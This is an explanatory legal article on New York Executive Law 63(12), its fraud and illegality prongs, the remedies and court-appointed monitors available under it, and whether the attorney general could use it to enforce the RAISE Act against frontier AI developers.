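# New York's Executive Law 63(12), court-appointed monitors and the enforcement of the RAISE Act

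## The attorney general's power, the monitor and the AI law in brief

Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law is a 1956 statute that lets the state attorney general sue anyone who commits repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business. It is best known from the civil fraud case against Donald Trump and his company. In November 2022 the judge in that case put the Trump Organization under an independent monitor, an outsider who watched the company and reported to the court. New York has since passed a law on advanced AI, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It lets the attorney general ask a court only for money. No court has decided whether the attorney general could sue under Section 63(12) and get a monitor if an AI developer kept breaking the RAISE Act.

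### The attorney general and the courts

The Office of the New York State Attorney General describes its head as both the "People's Lawyer" and the state's chief legal officer. As chief legal officer, the attorney general advises the executive branch and defends the state against lawsuits. As People's Lawyer, she brings cases on behalf of the public without needing a victim to hire her. Letitia James won the office in 2018 and has held it since 2019, according to her campaign site, James for NY.

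The attorney general usually acts against a business by filing a civil suit in the name of the people of the State of New York. She asks a judge to find that the company broke the law and to order it to remedy the violation. She has to show only that her account is more likely true than not, and a company that loses does not receive a criminal conviction. The consequences can be severe even without a criminal charge. Claims Journal (2025) reported that in January 2025 James obtained a $1.065 billion judgment, as part of a settlement, against Yellowstone Capital, a cash-advance company. She had accused it of misdescribing its advances to merchants, which often carried three-digit effective interest rates. Patel, Bushinski and colleagues (2025), in *NY Attorney General Secures $1 Billion Judgment for Illegal Loans*, add that the company had lent to more than 18,000 small businesses, that the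 settlement cancels over $534 million of what they still owed, and that Yellowstone is permanently barred from the cash-advance business.

Prosecution is mostly the work of district attorneys, the elected prosecutors of each county. Section 63, whose current text is in the New York State Senate's *General duties* (2025), gives the attorney general criminal powers only in listed situations. She can prosecute when the governor requires it, for instance, or when someone commits perjury in one of her own investigations, or in cases of deed theft and other crimes over real property. (Other statutes add to the list.)

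A regulator can fine a company without first going to court. The agency itself decides that the company broke a rule, normally after giving notice and holding a hearing, and sets the penalty. A judge becomes involved only if the company challenges the result. The RAISE Act allows both agency penalties and court enforcement. DIGIT, part of the state's Department of Financial Services, administers the act. It can impose penalties for certain failures to register or to pay the developer's share of running costs, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) explains. James can't impose fines herself. She has to persuade a judge, which is slower and less certain, but a judge can order much more than a fine.

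Many disputes never reach a judge. Under subdivision 15 of section 63, the attorney general may accept an "assurance of discontinuance", a written promise to stop, instead of suing. If the company breaks the promise, the breach counts in any later suit as prima facie proof that it violated the underlying law, which stands unless the company rebuts it.

New York's Supreme Court, despite its name, is the trial court. Appeals from it go to the Appellate Division, which has four regional departments; the First Department hears appeals from Manhattan. The Court of Appeals is the state's highest court. According to the New York State Unified Court System's *Court System Outline*, it has recently written opinions in about 175 cases a year and ruled on about 1,200 requests for permission to appeal in civil cases. Only the United States Supreme Court can overrule it, and only on a question of federal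 law. Most cases end before they reach the Court of Appeals, which is why so much of the law on section 63(12) comes from the First Department.

### Injunctions, money and monitors

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing something. A preliminary injunction applies while the case is pending, and a permanent one comes with the final judgment. Injunctions have force because the court can punish disobedience as contempt. In November 2026, *Here's What My Office Did This Week* (James, 2026) described a Syracuse landlord, William D'Angelo, who had ignored a court order to clear dangerous lead from his rental properties. James's office filed a contempt motion. D'Angelo now has 180 days to sell all of the properties and may never again own or manage rental units in New York.

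Restitution means giving people back what they lost. In a case that Newsday reported, an online seller had taken orders for game consoles and other expensive goods and never delivered them. The judge ordered it to repay every customer it had defrauded and kept the owner's bank accounts frozen. Disgorgement means making a company give up what it gained by the wrong, whether or not anyone lost money. An AI developer that reports a safety incident late has taken no customer's money, so there is nothing to restore, and it would be hard to put a figure on what the company gained from the delay. A court that wants to do more than impose a penalty will probably have to issue an injunction.

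An independent monitor is an outsider whom a court appoints to watch whether a company obeys an order and to report back. The company's managers stay in charge, whereas a receiver takes control of the business or its property. The attorney general's office already uses monitors. Gibson Dunn's *New York Attorney General Enforcement and Policy Update* (2026) reports that in its 2025 cases the office increasingly combined money with other remedies, including compliance monitors, and relied on them particularly in healthcare. But many of the cases listed ended in settlements, whose terms the companies had accepted. It is harder to get a judge to impose a monitor on a company that objects.

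### Section 63(12) against ordinary businesses

Jacob Javits, the attorney general when the legislature passed section 63(12), counted it among "powerful new weapons" against frauds on the public, and the Better Business Bureau backed it for much the same reason, according to Law360's *Trump's NY Civil Fraud Trial Spotlights Long-Criticized Law* (2024). They had in mind swindlers who preyed on consumers, but the statute reaches further. Its "fraud prong" covers deceptive conduct, and its "illegality prong" covers repeated violations of some other law. In *Understanding New York Executive Law § 63 (12)*, Allen and Vacco (2024) list nursing homes, debt relief companies and businesses that hardly deal with consumers among recent targets. (Vacco was the state's attorney general in the 1990s.) They say a business could face consequences including disgorgement, receivership and heavier reporting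 requirements.

A case against a pet shop illustrates the illegality prong. New York's Pet Lemon Law gives rights to people who buy a sick animal. In a December 2021 brief, hosted by Trellis (2021), the attorney general's lawyers alleged that a seller called Shake A Paw had sold sick puppies, refused the refunds the law required and misstated buyers' rights in its contract. Some of these allegations involved deception, but the attorney general could prove the charge of repeatedly violating the Pet Lemon Law without showing that the shop had lied.

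The case against SiriusXM, the satellite radio company, shows how much the choice of prong can matter. James sued in December 2023 because subscribers who wanted to cancel had to call or chat with an agent whose job was to keep them. She sought restitution, penalties and disgorgement, according to her announcement of the suit, which BK Reader's *SiriusXM Radio Sued for Trapping Consumers in Unwanted Subscriptions* reprints; the court papers add a permanent injunction. In November 2024 Justice Lyle Frank ruled on five claims in *People v Sirius XM Radio Inc* (2024), in the Supreme Court, New York County. James lost all three claims about fraud or deception. SiriusXM had told customers they would have to talk to an agent, which was true. That might be frustrating, Frank wrote, "but it is not deceptive." She also lost a fourth claim, but won the fifth, under a federal statute that requires online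 sellers of subscriptions to offer a simple way to cancel.

In a statement that Talkers (2024) reprinted, James said the court had found that SiriusXM illegally made cancelling complicated. That is accurate, but it describes the only one of the five claims that succeeded. The First Department unanimously upheld the decision in 2025. In April 2026 Frank granted an injunction in *People v Sirius XM Radio LLC* (2026), again in the Supreme Court, New York County, and ordered the company to hand over records of its New York subscribers going back to 2019. He will need the records to calculate the monetary relief, which is still undecided. James's lawyers have said they will probably seek disgorgement of fees from people who tried to cancel, gave up and went on paying.

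Smaller businesses also face these cases. In *Matter of James v. Scores* (2023), in the Supreme Court, Dutchess County, James sought a permanent injunction against repeated deceptive practices by a towing firm. A few years earlier, Justice Lucy Billings wrote the opinion in a case against Northern Leasing Systems and related companies over fraud and other illegal conduct in leasing equipment. Nobody has yet used the statute to enforce a safety law for a technology that might cause a catastrophe.

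### The RAISE Act

New York's law on advanced AI is article 44-B of the General Business Law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* (2026). The law applies to frontier developers, which are those that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. They must, among other things, publish a plan for limiting catastrophic risk and follow it. The text published by the New York State Senate lets the attorney general sue a large developer for any of a short list of violations, with penalties of up to $1 million for the first and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company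 just over the revenue threshold, $3 million is 0.6% of a year's revenue, and for the biggest developers it is a far smaller share. Penalties for separate violations can add up, but an attorney general might understandably want a stronger remedy.

### From a broken AI law to a monitor

As of early December 2026 the RAISE Act is not in force, so nobody has violated it, no attorney general has sued an AI developer under section 63(12) for breaking it, and no judge has appointed a monitor in such a case. New York has begun preparing to enforce it. DIGIT opened its registration portal for large developers on 10 November. A week later James announced that a new unit of her office, ASSET, will lead enforcement, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). Cristy Phillips, formerly special counsel in the office's Economic Justice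 Division, will run the unit.

If a large developer breaks the Act several times in 2027, James could get a monitor only if the answer to each of four questions is yes.

1. **Are the violations "illegality"?** The SiriusXM ruling shows that the attorney general can win a section 63(12) case by proving a breach of some other statute, even a federal one. But SiriusXM put a great many customers through the same cancellation process. A developer might miss two deadlines in a year, and a court would have to decide whether that is repeated or persistent enough. (A false public statement about safety might also come in under the fraud prong.)

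2. **May the attorney general use section 63(12) for them?** The developer would answer that the legislature chose a penalty for these violations and meant it to be the only one. James would point to section 1424 of the Act, in the New York State Senate's *Duties and obligations* (2026), under which the Act's duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law." Section 63(12) has been existing law for seventy years. Even if she is right about that, the developer could raise federal law, free speech and the limits of New York's reach over companies based elsewhere. Frank, for one, refused to let James recover money for SiriusXM customers outside New York who had dealt with agents outside New York.

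3. **May the court then appoint a monitor?** The word "monitor" appears nowhere in section 63(12). The remedies in its text are an injunction, restitution, damages and, in some cases, the cancellation of a business certificate. A trial judge appointed a monitor in the Trump case all the same, so the power has to come from somewhere, and how far that example carries depends partly on what the appeal courts did with the case afterwards.

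4. **Would a monitor work?** Accountants and retired judges know how to check a financial statement. Far fewer people could tell whether a developer had honestly tested a model for its ability to help someone build a biological weapon. The order itself is a further difficulty. Frank wrote that an injunction simply telling SiriusXM to obey the federal subscription law would have been too vague; his own named the sales tactics the company had to stop using. An order to an AI developer would have to be about as specific, because a monitor can't check compliance with an order that doesn't spell out what the company must do.

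## What counts as repeated or persistent fraud or illegality

Under section 63(12), the attorney general may go to the trial court whenever "any person" engages in "repeated fraudulent or illegal acts", or otherwise shows "persistent fraud or illegality", in the course of business. Repeated fraud, repeated illegality, persistent fraud and persistent illegality are each enough on their own. Justice Arthur Engoron's order appointing the monitor in *People v Trump* (2022) quotes the whole subdivision, including its definitions.

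### "Repeated", "persistent" and "business"

The legislature left the key words undefined in 1956. Law360 recounts that a committee of the New York State Bar Association complained that the bill was "drawn in too loose a manner" and asked who would decide what repeated or persistent fraud meant. The legislature added a definition of fraud in 1965 and defined "persistent" in 1975.

The 1975 amendment responded to a concern of Louis Lefkowitz, then attorney general, that judges were treating "persistent" as a synonym for "repeated". He cited *Urban Relocation*, a 1972 First Department decision that the Court of Appeals had affirmed. His memorandum to the governor, in the surviving papers for the New York State Legislature's *Laws of New York, Chapter 115* (1975), explained that "repeated" meant separate acts, "persistent" meant a continuing wrong, and either should be enough. The amendment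 therefore defined persistent fraud or illegality to include "continuance or carrying on of any fraudulent or illegal act or conduct".

Lefkowitz's department had requested the bill, and he was describing his own powers, so his memorandum isn't neutral evidence of what the legislature meant in 1956. But the words the legislature added in 1975 support his reading.

The 1975 text did not define "repeated", and it mentioned restitution but not damages. The legislature later added a definition and a reference to damages. "Repeated" now includes "repetition of any separate and distinct fraudulent or illegal act" or "conduct which affects ...". The first part of that definition echoes Lefkowitz's memorandum. On the natural reading, a single act is "repeated" if it affects two people. A defendant could argue that "repetition" applies to both parts, so that even conduct affecting thousands of people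 has to happen twice. But that would make the second part almost pointless, because doing something twice already counts as repetition, and courts generally avoid readings that leave part of a statute with no function.

Neither definition contains a number, a percentage or a minimum length of time. Both begin with "shall include", which usually introduces examples rather than a complete list. So the attorney general can argue that conduct the definitions don't mention also counts, but she would have to rely on the ordinary meaning of "repeated" or "persistent".

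The conduct must also occur in the "carrying on, conducting or transaction of business", which rules out, for example, a commuter who speeds every morning. The phrase excludes little else. Trump's lawyers argued in 2022 that the statute was for consumer protection, but Engoron called the argument "wholly without merit". He relied on *New York v Feldman*, a 2002 federal case in which the court noted that attorneys general had repeatedly used the statute on behalf of people who weren't consumers. The defendant can also be an individual. In 2013 Eric Schneiderman, then attorney general, sued Donald Trump and Trump's co-founder, Michael Sexton, as well as the businesses, over Trump University.

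The attorney general doesn't need to show that the state itself suffered an injury. In *People v. Trump* (2023), the First Department reasoned that when a legislature authorizes an official to sue over any repeated or persistent fraud or illegality, it necessarily gives that official authority to seek relief in court.

### The fraud prong

The 1965 definition of fraud starts with "any device, scheme or artifice to defraud", which sounds like deliberate cheating. It then adds "deception, misrepresentation, concealment, suppression, false pretense, false promise or unconscionable contractual provisions". Some of those words fit an innocent mistake as well as a lie, and an unconscionable contract term (one so unfair that a court won't enforce it) doesn't have to deceive anyone.

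Ordinary fraud, the kind for which one private party sues another, is much harder to prove. Law360 lists its elements, and the comparison comes out roughly like this:

| | Ordinary fraud | Fraud prong of section 63(12) |
|---|---|---|
| Falsehood | A false representation | Any deception, including concealment; a tendency to deceive is enough |
| Importance of the fact | Must be material | Relevant, but not required |
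| Intent to defraud | Required | Not required |
| Reliance by the victim | Required, and must be reasonable | Not required |
| Loss | Required | Not required |
| Repetition or persistence | Not required | Required |

The last row is the only one in which the attorney general has more to prove than a private plaintiff.

The rule on intent goes back at least to 1971 and a trial court's decision against a training school, Interstate Tractor Trailer Training. The court held that good faith was not an issue. It reasoned that the definition in section 63(12) was equivalent to one in the Martin Act, New York's securities fraud law, and that courts had already read the Martin Act to cover acts that tend to mislead the public whether or not anyone meant them to. There is also some evidence that the legislature knew what it was doing. In 1965 the state's Department of Commerce objected that the new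 definition went "well beyond the common law concept of a fraud" and did not require an intentional act, according to Law360. The legislature passed it anyway. (Opponents of a bill often exaggerate what it would do, so the objection doesn't settle the point, but it is hard to say that judges invented the rule.)

Engoron applied the rule in 2022 to Trump's apartment in Trump Tower. For years, Trump's financial statements had listed the apartment at 30,000 square feet, when it measured 10,996. Engoron held that it made no difference under section 63(12) whether the error was inadvertent, and added that he didn't believe it was.

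Courts judge a statement by whether it was liable to deceive, even if no particular reader relied on it. In a 2003 case against General Electric, the Appellate Division asked whether an act "has the capacity or tendency to deceive", considering gullible customers as well as careful ones. In *People v Orbital Publ. Group, Inc* (Edmead, 2016), the attorney general alleged that Orbital had mailed magazine offers that looked like bills, with boxes for a "control number" and an installment, and sender names such as "Publishers Billing Center". Orbital typically had no authority to act for the magazines and charged more than they did. It asked the court to dismiss the claim because the attorney general had not alleged that it meant to deceive or that anyone had relied on the mailings. Edmead refused because the attorney general didn't have to prove either.

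Loss matters for restitution but not for disgorgement. In 2014 the First Department allowed a disgorgement claim against the accounting firm Ernst & Young without any allegation of loss, and it repeated the point in the Trump case in 2023.

A private plaintiff who sues for compensation has to show that she believed the lie and lost money because of it. If the attorney general had to prove the same things, she would often have to wait for victims before she could stop a misleading practice, which is a reason to treat her differently.

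But she does still need a deception, as James's failed fraud claim against SiriusXM shows.

### Whether the statute creates a fraud claim of its own

All this assumes that section 63(12) itself makes repeated deception unlawful. It might instead only let the attorney general sue over fraud that another rule already forbids. In that case, if the other rule were the ordinary law of fraud, she would have to prove intent, reliance and loss.

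The leading decision is the First Department's *People v. Trump Entrepreneur Initiative LLC* (2016), which concerned Trump University. Schneiderman alleged that the business had misled more than 5,000 students, over 600 of them from New York, into paying up to $35,000 each for courses on real estate investing. The advertisements promised instructors "handpicked" by Trump, but Schneiderman said that Trump had picked none of them and that only one of the speakers at the live events had met him.

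The trial judge, Cynthia Kern, dismissed the fraud claim under section 63(12), and she had precedent for doing so. In a 2013 case against the brokerage Charles Schwab, the First Department had written that the statute "does not create independent claims". That court relied on *Cortelle*, a 1975 decision in which the Court of Appeals said that section 63(12) did not make the alleged frauds unlawful and only gave the attorney general standing to seek redress for wrongs that existed before the statute.

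In 2016 the First Department unanimously decided that its Schwab ruling had been a mistake. The parties in that case had never argued whether section 63(12) creates its own fraud claim, and *Cortelle* was about how long the attorney general had to sue. The judges also relied on earlier cases that had allowed such claims and on the statute's text. Section 63(12) defines fraud, authorizes a suit to stop it and lists the available relief, much like the Martin Act, which undisputedly creates its own claim.

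The argument from the text is good, but the support from the Court of Appeals is weaker. The First Department cited *Greenberg* (2013), in which the Court of Appeals left a fraud claim under section 63(12) standing without limiting it to ordinary fraud. Leaving a claim standing isn't the same as deciding that it exists, and the First Department had just criticized its own earlier judges for ruling on a point that nobody had argued. It also acknowledged that the Fourth Department's 2003 decision in *Frink America* pointed the other way, though it counted the Second and Third Departments on its side.

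The 2016 decision also has some internal tension. The court relied on the statute's broad definition of fraud to explain why the attorney general may sue without proving intent or reliance. But it explained why he had six years to sue by saying that the statute didn't cover a significantly wider range of fraud than the law had recognized before. Orbital's lawyers used this to argue that if the statute reaches only what was already fraud, then the old elements of fraud must come with it. Edmead rejected the argument. Trial courts in Manhattan have to follow the First Department, but the Court of Appeals does not.

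### The illegality prong

Nobody makes the same objection to the illegality prong, because everyone agrees that it enforces duties found in other laws. The attorney general must prove that the business broke such a duty, that the breach was repeated or persistent, and that it happened in the conduct of business. Section 63(12) gives her the right to sue and a set of remedies. The Court of Appeals called the statute a "procedural route" in its 1989 decision against Ford, and in *People v Credit Suisse* in 2018 the court said her standing to "redress liabilities recognized elsewhere in the law" was undisputed.

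In the Ford case, the duty came from another statute, the Lemon Law for new cars, which is similar to the pet law that James used against Shake A Paw. The car law required manufacturers to make repairs under warranty "at no charge" for two years or 18,000 miles, whichever came first. Ford's basic warranty ran for only 12 months or 12,000 miles. After that, an extended warranty covered the major components, but the owner had to pay the first $100 of each repair. In March 1986, Robert Abrams, the attorney general, sued under section 63(12) to stop the charge and get the money back.

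Ford's warranty told buyers plainly that they would have to pay the $100. The Lemon Law allowed a warranty to have conditions, and Ford argued that the payment was one. In *State by Abrams v. Ford Motor Co* (1989), the Court of Appeals answered that a manufacturer can't make a forbidden charge lawful by calling it a condition.

The trial court had refused to order refunds, partly because it found that Ford had not intentionally defrauded anyone. The Appellate Division reversed that part of the decision in 1988. Presiding Justice Mahoney wrote that restitution doesn't depend on fraud or bad faith, and that Ford had been enriched by money it had no right to collect. He added that the statute leaves restitution to the court's discretion. The Court of Appeals upheld the refunds. Ford had to end the policy and repay its customers, even though it had followed the policy openly and believed it was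 lawful.

The Trump University case also included an illegality claim, which at first went better than the deception claims. The State Department of Education had warned the business in 2005 that it needed a license to teach in New York. According to Schneiderman, the business kept holding live classes there for years without one. In October 2014, Kern ruled for the state on the license claim without a trial, but refused to do so on the other claims still before her. The license claim did not depend on whether the courses were any good or whether anyone had lied about them.

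James's one successful claim against SiriusXM, under the federal statute on online subscriptions, is a third example.

The attorney general can also bring a case when the parties disagree about the extent of a legal duty. In *People of the State of New York v. ELRAC, Inc*, Attorney General Eliot Spitzer used section 63(12) and another statute against the company behind Enterprise Rent-A-Car. The parties asked Justice Lebedeff to define when the company had to provide a legal defense for people driving its cars.

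But when the attorney general bases a claim on another law, that law's limits apply. If it forbids only intentional conduct, she must prove intent, even though she wouldn't need to under the fraud prong. For example, one of the crimes James alleged against the Trump Organization was falsifying business records, which New York's penal law prohibits only when done with intent to defraud. If the other law doesn't apply, the claim fails. Kern dismissed two more of Schneiderman's claims based on other laws, one over the use of the word "University" and one under a federal rule on a buyer's right to cancel.

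### Four hard cases

None of the decisions above depended on how much repetition is enough. Ford charged the same $100 under a standard warranty, and Trump University had thousands of students. The following cases are less clear-cut, and the answers are mostly inferences from the statute's wording.

Suppose a company must report certain events to the state by a deadline, and it sends two reports late in one year. Each late report is a separate and distinct illegal act, so the definition of "repeated" seems to cover them. The company could argue that the legislature was not worried about two slips among hundreds of punctual reports, but the statute sets no minimum percentage of violations. It would do better to argue about the remedy, because a court "may" grant all of what the attorney general asks for or only as much as seems proper. If both reports have since arrived and the company has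 repaired its procedures, a judge might find a violation but see little left to prohibit. An AI developer that missed two deadlines under the RAISE Act would be in roughly this position, if breaches of that act count as illegality under section 63(12).

A single false statement on a company's website, read by thousands of people, is one act, so the attorney general would rely on the statute's words about conduct that affects more than one person. The statute doesn't explain what "affects" means. Since nobody has to have relied on the statement, it would be odd to require much more than that people saw it. Still, a company could argue that a visitor who skimmed the page and forgot it was not affected. The attorney general can probably avoid that argument if the statement stayed up for months, because the deception continued and she can call it persistent. She would have more trouble with one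 false statement in one letter to one official, corrected the following week, because it is not repeated or, in any ordinary sense, persistent.

Lefkowitz wanted the 1975 amendment for cases such as continuing omissions. A business that never gets a required license, or never publishes a required document, has arguably failed only once, but the failure continues, and the amendment covers the continuance of illegal "conduct" as well as illegal acts. Trump University's missing license is an example. If a business hides something it ought to disclose, its silence may also count as fraud, which the statute defines to include "concealment" and "suppression". The statute sets no minimum duration, so a court would have to draw its own line between five years without a license, which is surely persistent, and a document published one day late, which surely isn't.

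The last case is an honest mistake that a company makes repeatedly. If the mistake produces false statements, good faith is no defense under the fraud prong. Under the illegality prong, whether good faith is a defense depends on the law the company broke. Ford's sincere misreading of the Lemon Law didn't help it, because that law had no exception for such mistakes.

Broken promises are harder to classify. In ordinary law a broken promise is fraud only if the person making it never intended to keep it. The fraud prong covers any "false promise", and in a 1992 case against American Motor Club the First Department held that false promises were sufficient without proof of a guilty state of mind. Read literally, that could make every business that repeatedly breaks its promises liable for fraud. A court would presumably want some sign that the promise was misleading when the company made it, such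 as the company having no means of keeping it. The wording of section 63(12) doesn't settle when a broken promise becomes fraud.

### How long the attorney general has to sue

The attorney general now has six years to sue under Executive Law 63(12). The courts and the legislature took a long time to settle on that limit, and the dispute over it bears on what kind of statute 63(12) is.

New York's Civil Practice Law and Rules give a plaintiff three years to sue over a liability created by statute, and generally six years for fraud. Which limit applied therefore depended on whether section 63(12) had created a new liability. In *Cortelle*, the Court of Appeals said that the fraud in question was already wrongful before the statute, so the three-year limit didn't apply. The First Department followed the same reasoning in 2016 and allowed six years for fraud claims under section 63(12) generally.

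The Court of Appeals disagreed in *Credit Suisse*. The attorney general had sued the bank in 2012 over mortgage-backed securities that it sold in 2006 and 2007, so a three-year limit would bar any claim that the statutes had created. As Davis Polk (2018) explains, the court applied a three-year limit to the Martin Act claim and said the same limit would apply to section 63(12) "to the extent" that it provides a stand-alone claim. But where the attorney general uses section 63(12) to enforce a liability found elsewhere, judges must "look through" it and apply that liability's time limit. The state would therefore have six years to sue if the bank's conduct met all the usual elements of fraud, but three if it was fraud only under the broader statutory definition.

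The same approach applied to the illegality prong, where the time limit would depend on the law the attorney general relied on. Because the court used the cautious phrase "to the extent," it did not decide whether the statute creates its own fraud claim, and that question is still open at that level.

In 2019 the legislature restored the longer period by adding section 213(9) to the rules. The new subdivision gives the attorney general six years to bring an action under either the Martin Act or section 63(12), and Law360 cites it for the current limit. The same deadline applies to fraud and illegality, so the attorney general no longer has to match her claim to an older wrong to determine whether it is timely. The amendment changed only the deadline. The "look through" rule is still a good description of how the illegality prong works, and the legislature didn't say whether the fraud prong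 stands alone.

### The criticism that the statute is too broad

The complaint is nearly as old as the statute. Law360 quotes a 1965 warning from the New York State Council of Retail Merchants that the new definition of fraud would give the state "a degree of power capable of swinging from enforcement to harassment". A business can't easily protect itself by acting in good faith, and it may be sued even if all its customers are satisfied.

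Steven Calabresi, a law professor at Northwestern University, made the modern version of this argument in 2024, when he said the case against Trump concerned "truly a victimless crime". Orin Kerr, then at Berkeley, replied without taking a position on the Trump case. He pointed out that the police can charge a drunk driver who gets home safely, and that nobody thinks the lack of a victim makes the law against drunk driving illegitimate.

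Kerr's analogy works well for injunctions, whose purpose is to prevent harm. It is less persuasive for the harshest remedies, because a drunk driver who hits nobody normally gets a lighter punishment than one who does. The Associated Press looked at nearly 150 cases under section 63(12) and found that victims and losses were key factors in almost every earlier case where a business had been dissolved. Judges therefore seem to have treated harm as important when choosing the remedy. The statute doesn't require them to, so this restraint depends on the judge.

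Critics also worry about a politically motivated attorney general. Mark Kelley and Lois Ahn reply in their Law360 article that this is an objection to the office, not to section 63(12), because the attorney general has other laws against deception, including the Martin Act and the state's consumer protection statutes. This is only partly convincing. The Martin Act covers securities and similar investments, and the consumer statutes cover conduct aimed at consumers. Section 63(12) has neither limit, and its illegality prong reaches well beyond deception, so an attorney general who wanted to go after a particular company would find it more useful than the alternatives.

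Trump is now asking the Court of Appeals to read the statute more narrowly (Simpson, *17 State Attorneys General Urge NY Court to Uphold Business Fraud Suit*, 2026). A coalition supporting the state argues that states should be able to police fraud even in private deals between sophisticated parties (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Joins Amicus Brief Supporting State's Right to Seek Accountability*, 2026).

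## What a court can order, and where the power to appoint a monitor comes from

The attorney general can gather evidence before she sues, whereas a private plaintiff usually has to sue first and gather most of it afterwards. Section 63(12) authorizes her to "take proof", which means collecting testimony and documents, and to issue subpoenas under the ordinary rules of civil procedure. She doesn't need a judge's permission, although a company can ask a judge to cancel or narrow a subpoena. She keeps this power after she files suit. In the Trump case, as Engoron recounts, James's office investigated for three years before it sued in September 2022, and it attached dozens of exhibits to its request for a preliminary injunction.

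### From notice to judgment

The attorney general applies to the trial court "on notice of five days", which gives the business a little time to find a lawyer and appear. The statute has no provision that lets the business avoid the case by fixing the problem within those five days.

The attorney general can bring an ordinary civil action, which may take years. The two sides exchange documents, question each other's witnesses under oath and argue motions before trial. Attorney General Letitia James sued the National Rifle Association (NRA), the gun-rights group, in 2020 and got a final judgment in December 2024.

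Or she can bring a special proceeding, which is much quicker. Her lawyers explained how it works in their brief against Shake A Paw, the pet shop, in Trellis' *People Of The State Of New York v. 5 Corners Pet Inc* (2021). The state files a petition with its evidence attached, and the business has to answer with evidence of its own. A bare denial isn't enough. If the papers reveal no real dispute about a fact that matters, the judge decides the case on the papers. If they do, the judge has to try the disputed facts "forthwith". (The brief is one side's argument, but this part of it mostly describes the procedural rules.)

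Against Shake A Paw, which bought hundreds of puppies a year, the state's evidence included affidavits from 28 customers, a veterinarian's sworn testimony and records from several animal hospitals. A small share of a business's transactions can be enough to bring a case. The same brief cites *Princess Prestige*, a 1977 case in which the Court of Appeals found that 16 transactions out of 3,600 were a sufficient basis to proceed under section 63(12).

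A special proceeding works best when documents can prove the case, as when the question is whether a business had a license on a given date. If the outcome depends on conflicting expert testimony, the judge will probably have to hold a trial anyway, so the state gains less by choosing the faster procedure.

### Orders while the case is pending

Even a fast case takes time, so the attorney general often asks for an order at the start. The most urgent kind is a temporary restraining order, which a judge can issue without first hearing from the business. It lasts until the two sides can argue about a preliminary injunction. James's lawyers asked for one that would stop Shake A Paw from acquiring more puppies, but they were willing to let the shop sell the animals it already had if the court oversaw the sales.

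A private plaintiff who wants a preliminary injunction in New York normally has to prove that she is likely to win, that the balance of hardship favors her and that she will otherwise suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that money can't compensate for. Engoron held in the Trump case that the attorney general does not have to prove irreparable harm when she sues under section 63(12), only the other two.

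This mattered because Trump's lawyers had argued that the state couldn't point to a single late loan payment in ten years. Under the ordinary test, that would have been a serious objection, because it is hard to see how a lender that is always paid on time suffers irreparable harm. Engoron treated the argument as irrelevant.

Engoron based this rule on *Beam Bike*, a 2022 First Department decision about a city enforcing its own ordinances. He extended the rule a little by applying it to the attorney general's enforcement of section 63(12). The extension seems sound because in both situations a public body is enforcing the law for the public's benefit, and lawmakers have already decided that the conduct is harmful enough to forbid.

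The attorney general still has to satisfy the rest of the test. This was easier in the Trump case because the defendants offered no affidavit from anyone with personal knowledge of the facts. It would be harder against a company with a knowledgeable engineer or accountant willing to support its account under oath. The judge also compares the hardship each side would suffer if he grants or refuses the order. Engoron thought the risk that the defendants would move assets out of New York clearly outweighed the burden on them. His order required them to give notice before selling assets but did not forbid the sales. A more burdensome order would be harder to justify, and a monitor is a considerable burden for a company that has not yet lost its case.

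### Final remedies

If the state wins, the judge chooses among several remedies, some of which section 63(12) doesn't mention.

| Remedy | Named in section 63(12)? | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Injunction | Yes | Orders the business to stop something or do something |
| Restitution | Yes | Gives people back what they lost |
| Damages | Yes | Compensates people for harm |
| Cancelling a certificate | Yes, "in an appropriate case" | Ends a business's registration under an assumed name |
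| Disgorgement | No | Takes away what the wrongdoer gained |
| Ban from an industry or office | No, but it is a kind of injunction | Keeps a person or company out of a line of work |
| Independent monitor | No | Checks whether the business obeys an injunction |
| Civil penalty | No | Punishes the violation itself; available only under some other statute |

Injunctions, disgorgement and monitors are "equitable" remedies. Equity is a body of judge-made law that gives judges wide discretion to fit a remedy to the circumstances. A judge exercises that discretion even if a jury has decided whether the defendant broke the law. The NRA wanted a jury to decide some questions that bore on these remedies. The First Department refused in *People v National Rifle Assn. of Am* (2024), partly because the jurors would have had to answer questions about the organization's present or future.

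The leading authority on final remedies is the state's case against Maurice Greenberg, the former head of the insurer AIG. Greenberg argued that the attorney general was no longer entitled to any relief against him. In 2013 the Court of Appeals let the case continue and said the trial court should decide first whether a ban from the securities industry, or from running a public company, would be appropriate. In 2016 it held that the attorney general can get a permanent injunction by showing "a reasonable likelihood of a continuing violation" in light of all the circumstances. Justice Joel Cohen quoted that test in his NRA decision, which AmmoLand's *Judicial Verdict in NRA Trial* reprints.

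A business that stops the conduct at issue before trial may still face an injunction. Wayne LaPierre, who ran the NRA for three decades, resigned just before trial and then argued that there was no longer any reason to bar him from office. The First Department upheld a ten-year ban in June 2026, in *People v National Rifle Assn. of Am., Inc* (2026). Quoting an older case, the judges wrote that a defendant who has merely stopped is "free to return to his old ways", and LaPierre had hinted that he might come back if his health improved. His ban rested on a provision of New York's not-for-profit law about removing officers, so it isn't direct authority on what section 63(12) allows. But the attorney general does ask for bans under section 63(12), as when she sought to bar the owners of Shake A Paw from selling live animals under any business name.

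Disgorgement is the clearest example of a remedy that courts have allowed without finding it in the statute's text. In the Ernst & Young case of 2014, the First Department described it as a way to deter fraud by making it unprofitable. In *Greenberg* in 2016, the Court of Appeals accepted that disgorgement may be available in an appropriate case. The Ernst & Young judges were discussing claims "based on fraudulent activity", so it is less certain that a business must give up its gains from conduct that was illegal but deceived nobody. Frank may have to decide that in the SiriusXM case. The amount can also be too high. In 2025 the First Department threw out the award against Trump as an excessive fine.

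Section 63(12) does not provide for civil penalties, so to seek them the attorney general has to add a claim under a statute that does. In the Shake A Paw brief hosted by Trellis, her lawyers asked for penalties under the Pet Lemon Law and other animal and consumer statutes, but described the relief under section 63(12) as injunctions, restitution and damages. The state's main consumer protection statute allows penalties of up to $5,000 per violation, or $10,000 if the consumer is a senior citizen, according to Gibson Dunn.

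### The argument for a power to appoint monitors

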